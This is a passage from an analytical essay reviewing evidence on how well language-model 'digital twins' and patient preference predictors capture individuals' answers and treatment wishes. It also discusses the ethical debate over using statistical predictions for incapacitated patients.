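People also tire of questions. Saracay and colleagues capped their conversations at 20 questions, based on an earlier estimate of how many questions people will tolerate before they give up. A frightened patient may tolerate far fewer. Ruth's assistant should therefore ask about matters where people differ and a mistake would hurt, such as whether to give the odds at all, and use a default for paragraph length.

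## How much of an individual language models capture

An assistant cannot ask Ruth about everything, so it has to predict some of what she wants from what she has already told it. The most encouraging evidence that language models can do this comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans who resembled the country's population in age, race, region, education and politics. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for two hours about their life stories and their views on subjects such as race and policing, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. The researchers then gave a language model each person's full transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to answer questions as that person would. Researchers often call a model used this way a digital twin.

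The twins answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour. They chose the same option as the real person 69% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81% of their own answers. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the main result, that the twins reproduced the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants did.

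On the same measure, twins that received only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71%, so the interviews helped. But in economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger, twins with interviews made errors about as large as twins with only demographics. A revised version of the paper, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, reports 83% for interviews, 82% for survey answers, 86% for both together and 74% for demographics. Interviews, survey answers or both therefore beat demographics by 8 to 12 points, and an interview is hardly better than a set of survey answers.

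### A high score without personal information

A program can score well on this measure without any information about the person. Suppose 75% of people answer yes to a question, and people repeat their own answers 85% of the time. A program that predicts yes for everybody is right 75% of the time, so it scores 0.75/0.85, or 88%.

The same problem affects measures of distance, because the average is close to most people's answers even when it is far from Ana's. Ahn and colleagues showed this with real data by rescoring digital twins that Olivier Toubia and colleagues had built from about 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins were 89.0% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, while predicting that each person would give the other participants' average answer was 92.6% as accurate.

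A program's score can also exceed 100% when its accuracy is divided by people's own consistency. On a yes-or-no question, people who give their settled answer 80% of the time repeat themselves only 68% of the time, so a program that correctly predicted every settled answer would score 0.80/0.68, or 118%. This happens because a person's earlier answer contains noise that their settled answer doesn't.

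Park and colleagues' twins did better when given interviews than when given demographics, so these objections don't show that the twins failed to capture individuals. But the comparison with people's repeated answers used the answers themselves, not how far each person's answers differed from the average answer to each question. The 85% therefore reflects knowledge of people in general as well as knowledge of the person.

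### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, tested twins on mostly new questions. The researchers, from Columbia University and elsewhere, designed 19 preregistered studies on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods, hiring by algorithm and sharing news, and measured 164 outcomes. The participants came from the group that Toubia and colleagues had surveyed, so each twin could draw on about 500 earlier answers covering personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and demographics.

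Accuracy here is 1 minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. The correlation shows whether twins tended to give higher answers to a question when the people they represent did.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
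| No model, random answers | 0.629 | – |

Nearly all the accuracy came from knowledge that applies to everybody. Even a score of 0.748 is less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the midpoint of a scale would score 0.75 if people's answers were spread evenly along it.

The personal data did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins given full records might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point on average, but only the second pair shows who feels less in control. On one such question, full records raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

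A correlation of 0.197 is still low. If the answers and predictions were normally distributed, comparing two people's twins would correctly identify who gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Without any personal data, the correlation is above zero only because some participants saw different versions of the same question.

The version published in *Science Advances* in 2026 is more critical than the first draft. It describes the gain in accuracy over a model with no personal data as statistically significant but arguably negligible. According to the heading of the accompanying news release, reproduced in Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, digital twins perform more like generic personas than like the people they are modeled on.

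Peng and colleagues support this by comparing how far apart the answers were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of twins with full records differed on average by 0.132 from those of twins with demographics, by 0.175 from those of a model with no personal data, and by 0.252 from the real people's answers. They conclude that twins stay too close to the model's default and rely too heavily on demographics. Some of the 0.252 gap would remain even for a very good twin, however, because people's own repeated answers in the earlier survey differed by about 0.18. Twins also varied less than the people they represented on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This is further evidence of the problem, although a cautious predictor should also vary less than people do.

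The twins also misrepresented people in ways that more personal data might not fix. Their answers showed more trust in other people and in technology than the participants' did, and they correctly answered factual questions that many participants got wrong. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views.

### How much is there to predict?

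A low correlation could mean that the model misses something stable about each person, or that people's answers are mostly noise. To find out, Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions that Toubia's participants had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. After subtracting the item means, they divided the remaining variance as follows:

| Part of people's deviations from the item means | Share of variance |
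|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% |
| Person signal | 6.4% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

The two kinds of signal add up to 61.2%, the most that any predictor could explain. The twins explained 5.28%, about 9% of that maximum, so most of what they missed was stable.

The twins recovered about a third of the person signal, the general tendency to give high or low answers, but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of it. They do not recover all of it because an earlier answer contains noise of its own. Of the 38.8 points of noise, 37.5 are specific to one question on one occasion. Once each person's average deviation is removed, the share of an earlier answer that is signal is

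54.8 / (54.8 + 37.5) ≈ 59%

which is close to the figure that Ahn and colleagues measured.

The last column below converts these percentages into reductions in prediction error. It shows how much a predictor, after the best possible rescaling of its predictions, would reduce the typical error compared with predicting the item mean for everyone. If the predictor explains a share R² of the variance, the error falls by a fraction 1 − √(1 − R²).

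| Predictor | Variance in deviations explained | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | 5.3% | 3% |
| Person's own earlier answer | 37% | 21% |
| Perfect knowledge of the stable signal | 61.2% | 38% |

Real twins do not come with the best rescaling. Ahn and colleagues scored the twins' predictions as they stood, on this dataset and three others, and the item mean was more accurate every time:

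| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of item means | Variance in deviations the model explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 Columbia studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Toubia's survey | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American election survey, 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item means came from other participants' answers to the same questions, which the models did not see and a researcher asking a completely new question would not have. But a developer needs this baseline to tell whether a model has learned about individuals, and few use it. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on simulated respondents and found only six that compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. None of the six reported how well the item mean would have predicted those answers.

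The predictions contain a small amount of real information about the individual. The Columbia twins explained 4.44% of the variance when matched with their own participants, but at most 0.036% in 10,000 attempts when Ahn and colleagues reassigned them to other participants in the same study.

### Missing information or a failure to use it?

The twins might do badly because the records lack relevant information, or because the model fails to use it. Ahn and colleagues tested this with ridge regression, which predicts an answer from a weighted sum of facts about a person and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. For each question, they fitted the weights to some participants' records and answers, then used them to predict the answers of participants left out of the fitting.

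In Toubia's survey, the rule explained 15.35% of the variance in deviations, and the language model explained 5.28%. In the Columbia studies, the figures were 9.00% and 4.44%. The records therefore contained at least two or three times as much information about these people as the model extracted. But 15.35% is only a quarter of the stable signal, so the records either lacked the rest or contained it in a form that the rule could not use.

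The comparison favored the rule, which was based on data showing which facts had gone with which answers, while the language model had to predict answers without that data. In an early version of the Columbia paper, Peng and colleagues estimated that a conventional machine-learning model would need answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation on a new question. A language model may therefore be the better choice for a question that nobody has answered before. Once a few hundred people have answered it, a statistical rule may do better, as such rules usually did when compared with clinicians.

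The question's topic also makes a large difference. On ten of the repeated questions, which asked whether participants supported particular policies, the model recovered person-by-item signal equal to 13.4% of the variance in deviations, compared with 0.4% on 29 questions unrelated to that task. People's views were about equally stable in both sets, with person-by-item signal making up 55.7% and 49.7% of the variance. The model therefore captured about a quarter of what was distinctive about people's policy views, but less than a fiftieth of what was distinctive in their answers to the other 29 questions.

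This is likely because the records included party and ideology, which help predict policy views. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, found that GPT-4o could reproduce the correlations between people's attitudes and predict some attitudes from others. Political attitudes are correlated in ways a model can learn from text, but little of that text would help it predict from a person's party how they want to hear bad news.

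The Columbia results complicate this explanation, because the twins' correlations there were lower for political outcomes than for others. But the questions were different. One study asked how participants viewed people who donate to both parties, and a participant's own party may not predict that view well.

Relevant records can be nearly as useful as complete ones. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) had models predict people's answers to personality questionnaires from different amounts of information. Models given only the answers most closely related to the trait did nearly as well as models given everything on file, and sometimes better. For Ruth, a single remark about how her mother's doctors broke the news might be more useful than her answers to hundreds of survey questions.

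### Training on people's answers

Developers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on answers from real people. Ahn and colleagues examined two such models and found that both became worse at predicting individuals. The person-by-item signal they recovered fell from 4.31% of the variance to 1.71% on the Columbia studies, and from 5.67% to 0.52% on Toubia's survey.

In the Columbia studies, fine-tuning increased the spread of the twins' answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the differences between twins matched the differences between their human counterparts less well than before. Someone who looked only at the spread would have thought the training had worked.

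Training can also appear to work if researchers test a model on the same studies they trained it on. One model explained 7.57% of the variance in deviations on the 170 experiments used in its training, but 0.73% on 40 others. An older general model without this training explained 1.77% on those 40.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes Chiron, a single model built to measure psychological traits, predict individuals and simulate populations. Some of its training data pair people's essays or Reddit posts with their own scores on questionnaires about anxiety, depression or personality. From these pairs, a model could learn links between writing and traits that it would not learn from general training. The right test would be how well it predicts the ways individuals differ from other people, on questions and people not in its training data.

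### People with extreme traits

Average errors can also hide how badly a model does for unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models answer a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. The researchers compared the resulting trait scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the scores in the dataset.

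For openness to experience, GPT-4 had an average error of 0.50 points when it answered one item at a time. Drawing scores at random from a large population gave an error of 0.68. But the average concealed large differences:

| People's actual openness | GPT-4's average error |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | about 1.1 |
| Middle half | about 0.4 |
| Highest quarter | about 0.2 |

These Facebook users were unusually open, with a median openness score of 4.25. The errors are roughly what one would see if GPT-4 gave nearly everybody a high score, which would be about right for most of the group but far too high for the least open. The posts may have contributed little, because two of the other models had an error of only 0.47 without reading any.

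Any predictor with weak evidence should shrink its estimates toward the average, so some loss of accuracy at the extremes is unavoidable. But shrinking toward the right average would not produce such an uneven pattern. GPT-4's default seems to have been too high even for this group.

GPT-4 did better when it was given a person's trait scores and asked to answer accordingly, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism. It expressed unusual personalities more reliably than it inferred them from posts. This supports letting people describe themselves, although a statement like "I'm not very adventurous" is less precise than a set of trait scores.

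The study is small, its models are old, and its data come from a single set of Facebook posts. People may reveal less about themselves in public posts than in conversations with an assistant.

### Facts about a household

The best recent correlations come from *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), which used a very different kind of question. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed members of the same households since 1984. They used up to 766 answers from each person and tested the twins on 183 other questions. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.590, but these came from different models. With no personal information, one of the models scored 65% to 66%.

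With a correlation of 0.590, a twin would correctly identify which of two people gave the higher answer about 70% of the time, again assuming normality. This is far better than the Columbia twins did. The models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so a more powerful model is unlikely to explain the difference.

The choice of questions probably explains much of it. Only 3.8% of the test questions, or about seven, concerned attitudes, values or personality. Most were about migration, housing, work, income and similar facts. From a record that somebody rents a flat and has retired, a model can infer a good deal about their mortgage and working hours. It can infer very little about how Ruth wants to hear her prognosis from the fact that she rents her flat.

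The best model's correlation rose from 0.299 with basic demographics to 0.590 with all the records, though most of the gain came from the first three quarters of the questions. Models were more accurate when given the original questions and answers than when given a written summary. The gain from personal data over none was also much larger than in the Columbia studies. However, Ahn and colleagues point out that Kinzinger and Hartmann did not compare each twin with a baseline that predicts the average answer to each question for everyone.

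### Do newer models do better?

Most of the twins in these studies ran on GPT-4.1 or older models, and language models have improved a great deal since. But better models did not produce better twins within the period the studies cover. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got the best overall results, a correlation of 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. On the same studies, Ahn and colleagues found that GPT-5, DeepSeek and two Gemini models each explained between 2.19% and 3.44% of the variance in deviations, compared with 4.44% for GPT-4.1.

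Zhang and Ma tested more recent models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on Toubia's survey. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Most correlations across people on the same item were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across one person's answers to different questions were much higher, but item means alone can produce these because almost everyone gives high answers to some questions.

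The newest evidence comes from Bang, Kim and Min's *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026). In October 2026 they gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of people who had taken an American opinion survey. The model answered 14 questions on climate, taxes, financial regulation, infrastructure and veterans' care as each person might. Party explained 7.6 times as much of the variation in the model's answers as in the real ones. Within each party, the model's answers varied only 41% as much as the real ones, and its answers on unrelated issues were 4.6 times as strongly correlated.

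On all these measures, GPT-6.1-Sol was further from the human data than two smaller open models. Part of the reason may be that GPT-6.1-Sol answered all 14 questions in one go, while the smaller models answered each separately. Seeing its earlier answers may make a model's later ones more consistent with them. The personas also contained only six facts, so a model had little to go on besides party and ideology. The experiment shows that a recent model still stereotypes people when given little information about them, but it did not test how well the same model would predict somebody's answers from a long record.

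Bang and colleagues' solution also shows why a realistic population is not enough to capture individuals. They gave each simulated person some random departures from their party's usual views, such as being noticeably more liberal on climate than most fellow partisans. With the smaller models, this made the population's opinions much more like real ones. But because the departures were assigned at random, a real Republican who favours strict climate rules could get a persona who dissents only on taxes. Bang and colleagues state that their method does not match individual respondents.

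Interviewing people does not guarantee that a model will match them either. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office workers about how they work and used the interviews to build a language-model twin of each worker. They then compared the workers' opinions of new AI product ideas with the twins' opinions. They describe the twins as "distribution-calibrated but identity-imprecise", meaning that the twins approximated the overall spread of the workers' opinions but failed to replicate the individual workers.

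None of these studies measures how well a model as recent as GPT-6.1-Sol uses full records to predict individual deviations. A stronger model might find connections that GPT-4.1 missed, and the ridge regression shows that it did miss some. But a stronger model won't help where the records lack the relevant information, for example if nothing in someone's file bears on whether they like metaphors.

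### From survey answers to values

The person-by-item signal is also an imperfect measure of what people value, because it includes any response that stays the same for four weeks, even if it reflects a repeated misunderstanding of the question or a lasting but trivial taste. Many of the repeated questions came from psychology experiments, where an answer may depend more on how people reason than on what they care about.

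A person's deepest values could be easier to predict than their survey answers, because somebody who cares above all about honesty will probably show it in many situations. Those values could also be harder to predict, because people may reveal them only when a decision is serious. None of these studies asked participants what they would endorse on reflection, so they do not show which is true. Much of an assistant's work, however, involves narrow questions like those in a survey. One example is whether to put the survival odds in the first sentence, and Ana's answer may not follow from anything else about her.

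The results also come from models that had to predict a person's answer without asking for it. One earlier answer to the same question recovered almost six times as much of the person-by-item signal as the twins did from hundreds of answers to other questions. An assistant that can ask Ana directly should therefore rely heavily on what she says. As a rough guide, if her question were typical of the 49, the shrinkage formula would use the shares of signal and noise to give one answer a weight of 0.61. Her answer of 85, against an average of 60, would lead to an estimate of 60 + 0.61 × 25, or about 75, which is much closer to her stable position of 79 than the average is.

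This works only for questions she has already been asked. Ahn and colleagues observe that standing in for a person also means answering questions nobody has asked them, for which there is no earlier answer to use.

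## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot be asked

Hospitals sometimes need to know what treatment a patient would want when the patient never said and no longer can. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, describe the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops at home. An ambulance crew revives her, but the lack of oxygen has severely damaged her brain. Six months later she has barely recovered, and doctors diagnose a persistent vegetative state. A feeding tube keeps her alive, and the doctors ask her family whether to continue the feeding or let her die. S left no written instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

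In many places the family must use substituted judgement, which means deciding as the patient would have decided, rather than choosing what they themselves prefer or think best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would choose in her present circumstances if she were able to, and the claim is that other people should do what she would have chosen. The main alternative is to choose whatever best promotes the patient's overall well-being. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that the patient's preferences are central even then.

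### How often relatives are right

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarize their 2006 review of 16 studies. The studies presented 151 hypothetical situations to 2,595 pairs of people, each made up of a patient and the person who would decide for that patient, usually a relative. The patient said which treatments they would want, and the other person independently predicted the answers. In one situation, the patient had been in a coma for months after a stroke and was unlikely to wake, and the question was whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stopped. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the predictions were right about 68% of the time.

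People whom patients had chosen to decide for them predicted the patients' wishes no more accurately than next of kin chosen by law, and doctors were less accurate than either. Evidence is mixed on whether discussing the patient's wishes beforehand improves accuracy. Some research found no improvement, and *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, reports that such discussions mainly make relatives less likely to say they don't know. But the review *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study in which relatives who had discussed the patient's preferences were clearly more accurate. The median accuracy across the review's studies was 71%.

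These percentages can make relatives seem to know more about the individual than they do, for the same reason that digital twins can score well by predicting the average. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered what to do after a stroke. Relatives predicted 76.5% of the patients' choices. The published counts show how well someone would have done by predicting the most common answer for every patient:

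| Choice | Relatives' accuracy | Accuracy of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| The drug or a place in a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |

Nobody can be certain of the most common answer in advance, but it is easy to guess in the first case. The study also measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected if the relatives' predictions were matched to patients at random. Kappa was never higher than 0.18.

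Relatives may misjudge a patient because they cannot fully set aside their own wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates wanted to follow their partner's wishes, but suggests that differences in how people view risk may explain some of their errors. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also reports that about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences in ways that are hard to predict, so a husband who correctly remembers what his wife said five years ago could still be wrong about what she wants now.

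### Predicting from similar patients

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a simple rule could predict patients' wishes as well as relatives do. Surveys had found that most Americans would not want life-saving treatment if they could never again reason, remember or communicate. In one survey of 1,311 adults, 75% said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of regaining those abilities, and that they don't want it otherwise.

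In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. Many of them gave no exact chance of recovery, so the researchers had to apply the rule according to whether the description sounded hopeful. Still, the rule used only the patient's medical situation and did as well as people who had known the patient for years. But like the rule for the nurses, it is wrong about every patient who disagrees with the majority, while relatives may recognize some of those patients.

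In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. Researchers would survey a large population about which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and record facts such as age, religion, education, health, general values and experience of illness. They would then fit a statistical model that predicts preferences from these facts. Doctors would enter the facts about an incapacitated patient and get the probability that the patient would want each treatment. For S, the result might be that 80% of young women with similar backgrounds would refuse tube feeding.

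Somebody has to decide which facts the model may use. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, points out that they must also decide how to weigh those facts, and that there may be several reasonable answers. This is the reference class problem again, and here two reasonable models could give different answers about whether S should live.

### A model trained on the patient's own words

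Earp and colleagues propose a personalized predictor. Developers would take a language model and train it further on material by or about S. This could include:

- her emails, blog posts, medical records and transcribed conversations with doctors
- her answers, while healthy, to questions about hypothetical treatments
- her choices in experiments that make people trade one outcome against another
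- what her family says she would have wanted

The developers could also start from a model already trained on a population survey. The finished model would predict which treatment S would want, how strongly she would want it, and how she would want others to make the decision. It might predict that she would want feeding to continue even though most women like her would not.

Nobody had completed and formally tested such a model by April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. The evidence comes from simpler systems. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes those closest to practice, three models that used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and ageing to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and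 breathing stopped. One used demographics, another used facts that a medical record would probably contain, and the third also used information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. As with relatives' predictions, one would have to compare this figure with the accuracy of always predicting the majority's answer to judge how well the model distinguished between individuals.

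Two other tests gave GPT-4 some of a patient's earlier choices and had it predict another. Both used synthetic patients, which the researchers generated from real patients' answers:

| Synthetic patients | Earlier choices shown | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people with a history of cancer | 28 | 70.5% |
| 605 kidney patients | 1 | 75.5% |
| 605 kidney patients | 5 | 80.0% |

In the cancer study, *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, the options differed in survival, health limitations and cost. Given only five earlier choices, GPT-4 was right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the kidney study, also by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, asked patients to choose between donor kidneys. GPT-4 did well there after seeing a single choice, probably because most people want a kidney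 that works for longer. The 4.5-point gain from one choice to five is a better measure of how well it learned individual tastes. Like the simulated users in tests of reward models, these patients differed only in the weights they gave to a few features.

Nobody can ask S whether a prediction about her is right. If doctors stop feeding her, they will never find out, and if she recovered, the experience might have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors against healthy people's answers to hypothetical questions, and against the answers of patients who are about to lose the ability to decide. Records of past decisions are a poor substitute. The developers of a resuscitation predictor wrote on a BMJ blog that they could not decide whether to train it on the resuscitation status a patient had or the one the patient would have wanted.

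### The objection from bare statistics

Suppose a predictor knows that 90% of people like S would refuse feeding. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares this with a well-known legal puzzle. A blue bus hits Jane's car. One company runs 99% of the city's blue buses and another runs 1%, and a somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the smaller company. If the witness is right 80% of the time, there is still about a 96% chance that the larger company owned the bus. A civil court requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, yet the great majority of American courts would not hold the larger company liable on this evidence. Legal scholars usually say that Jane needs some evidence about this particular bus.

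Sharadin then imagines a hospital doing something that nobody has proposed. Your advance directive refuses palliative care in exactly your present condition, but the hospital gives it to you anyway because 99.94% of people like you want it. People sometimes make mistakes about their own preferences. Suppose one person in 100 writes the opposite of what they want. Of a million people like you, 9,994 would refuse the care by mistake and only 594 would mean it. The hospital would be right to think that your directive is probably a mistake, but many people would still feel that it had wronged you.

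Sharadin argues that if bare statistics are a serious problem in court, they are also a serious problem in hospitals, and that whatever explains one case should explain the other. He does not conclude that predictors are wrong.

A court that finds the evidence against the bus company insufficient, however, can leave things as they are. A hospital has no such neutral option with S, because continuing to feed her may be just as contrary to her wishes as stopping. A directive, unlike anything in S's case, is an instruction as well as evidence of what someone wants. A competent patient may refuse treatment even if the doctors think the patient will regret it, so overriding a directive is wrong whatever the statistics. S gave no instruction for a prediction to override.

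### Does the personal version escape?

Earp and colleagues designed the personalized predictor partly to answer this objection, since it would use evidence about S herself. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that it fails whether or not S's emails contain a relevant statement. If they don't, the model will fall back on patterns among other people. For example, if people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support, and S does both, it might predict that she would refuse too. The family could easily mistake this for a prediction based on her values, particularly if the model imitates her voice. If her emails do contain a relevant statement, the family should read it themselves. They could then see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking, which are details that training may discard.

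Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find relevant passages in S's messages and show them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would interpret the passages.

Her argument is strongest when the evidence is either very clear or nearly irrelevant. A message in which S says she would never want to live in a vegetative state doesn't need a model to interpret, and shopping records are poor evidence of her wishes. But S may have left twenty weak clues, such as a comment on a film, a remark about a grandparent's care and an occasional visit to church. Somebody has to combine them, and experts who combined facts by judgement usually did no better than a formula and often did worse. A model might therefore be useful even when no single clue is decisive.

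But it would still have to learn from other people how to combine the clues. Suppose that 75% of people would refuse feeding in S's condition. S once wrote admiringly about a family who cared for an unconscious son for years. Suppose also that such remarks are four times as common among people who would want feeding as among those who would refuse it. Her remark then raises the odds that she would want feeding from 1:3 to 4:3, or from 25% to 57%. The factor of four comes from other people. Her parents would also rely on other people if they took the remark as a sign that she would want feeding, because they would be assuming that people who say such things usually mean them.

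So the personal version narrows the comparison group to people who have written what S wrote. It still improves on demographics in an important way, because her remark probably depended on what she thought about tube feeding. She would be a 26-year-old woman whatever she thought, just as the larger company would own 99% of the blue buses whichever bus hit Jane. A developer could test how far a prediction depends on such evidence by removing S's relevant statements, or replacing them with opposite ones, and running the model again. If the prediction stayed the same, the model would be predicting from her demographics and only imitating how she writes.

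Earp and colleagues also cite the digital twins that scored 85%, although much of that score came from knowledge of people in general. Marchegiani adds that those twins used the interview transcript as input, which is different from training a model on years of messages.

### Accuracy and respect

Even a correct prediction of S's wishes might not respect her. Earp and colleagues discuss a view they attribute to Stephen John, that a decision for a patient should rest only on reasons the patient accepted or would have accepted. If S would refuse feeding because she valued independence, her age and education are not her reasons. On this view, doctors who stopped feeding her because of her age and education would do what she wanted without following her judgement.

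Earp and colleagues reply that knowing what a patient wants is useful even to someone who does not know why. If a family knows that a grandfather in a coma would refuse treatment when his chance of full recovery is below 25%, they can act on that without knowing his reasons. They add that a language model can give reasons for people to check. It might cite an email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could not speak after a stroke. The family can confirm that the email exists and decide how seriously he meant it, but they cannot tell from the explanation whether the email produced the prediction.

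Patients may also care about who decides. Shalowitz and colleagues list respect for the family and the effect on them as considerations separate from accuracy. S might have wanted her husband to decide even if he was more likely than a computer to get it wrong, because he has to live with the result and she trusted him with other important decisions. If so, letting the more accurate predictor decide would satisfy her preference about treatment but violate her preference about who chooses it.

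Earp and colleagues would have the model predict these preferences too, but this works badly when the question is whether to trust the model. If it predicts that S would have wanted to rely on its advice, the family has reason to look for other evidence. They recommend using a predictor alongside relatives and doctors, and they expect it to relieve relatives who feel solely responsible for a death. It could also make their position harder, because S's husband might believe that she would want to live but feel unable to say so after seeing a prediction with an 80% chance that she would not.

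Her husband and parents already disagree, so their right to speak for her does not settle what to do. A predictor might help, but some critics argue that it should clearly outperform relatives before anyone uses it to question their judgement or resolve their disputes. Beating relatives by a few points on hypothetical resuscitation questions does not meet that standard.

### A right to be an exception

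Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that nobody should presume a statistical rule fits a particular person just because it is accurate on average. Before using such a rule to make a decision that could seriously harm someone, a decision-maker must take proper care to rule out that the person is an exception. The care required grows with the possible harm, so a brief look is enough for trivial decisions.

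They set three conditions for using a rule:

- The decision-maker has assessed how much harm the decision could do.
- The rule takes enough relevant information about the person into account.
- The remaining uncertainty is low enough to justify the harm, and whoever makes the final decision knows how large it is.

The last condition matters because more information about a person cannot remove all doubt. Adding details leaves fewer similar people to learn from, as it did with Ruth and the nurses. Some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data. Cen and Raghavan imagine deciding at birth whether to imprison a child for life because the child might commit murder. No amount of information available on that day could justify it. In S's case, there may be no fact to discover, because she may never have formed a view about tube feeding.

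Whether a rule respects the right depends on its method, not on whether its results are correct. People therefore cannot invoke the right just because they dislike a result. If a judge sentenced people by flipping a coin, some would get the correct sentence, but the method would still be unacceptable. This makes the right useful where nobody can observe the correct answer, as with S.

Cen and Raghavan also worry about scale. A relative's mistake affects one patient, but if every hospital used the same predictor, the same kinds of unusual patients would get the wrong treatment everywhere.

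If wrongly letting S die would be four times as bad as wrongly keeping her alive, doctors should stop feeding her only when they are at least 80% sure that she would refuse feeding. A survey showing that 75% of people would refuse is not enough. If S had also made a remark that is twice as common among people who would refuse as among those who would not, the probability would rise to 86%, and stopping would be justified.

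### The harm of refusing the rule

But if doctors had only the 75% figure and cautiously continued feeding everybody, they would keep 75 of every 100 such patients alive against their wishes to protect the other 25. That may be the right choice if a wrongful death is four times as bad as wrongly keeping someone alive. Cen and Raghavan advise choosing the less harmful option when uncertainty is too high. This is easier in their legal examples, where a judge can choose a lighter sentence, than in S's case, where her family disagrees about which option would harm her.

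Robyn Dawes argued more generally against rejecting statistical rules on ethical grounds. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), he presented evidence that even crude formulas that give every fact the same weight predict better than clinical intuition, and he answered ethical objections to using them for important decisions about people. He later concluded from Paul Meehl's research that professionals owe the people they serve the best predictions available, so they should use a relevant statistical rule instead of intuition whenever one exists.

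Suppose a predictor is right about 75 of 100 patients and relatives are right about 68. A hospital that relies on relatives because the predictor seems impersonal gives seven more patients a treatment they would not have chosen. Those patients are just as badly off as patients a computer misjudged, but they are harder to notice because nobody has a record of what the predictor would have recommended.

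Dawes's argument depends on the rule being more accurate for the decision at hand. For patient preferences, the evidence of this is still limited, since the simple rule was only as accurate as relatives and the Swiss models covered one hypothetical question. The argument also treats all mistakes as equally serious and leaves out any wish to have a relative decide. But where a predictor is more accurate and the patient cared mainly about getting the right treatment, Dawes has the stronger case. Any standard of care that excludes the predictor for being too uncertain should also exclude a less accurate relative.

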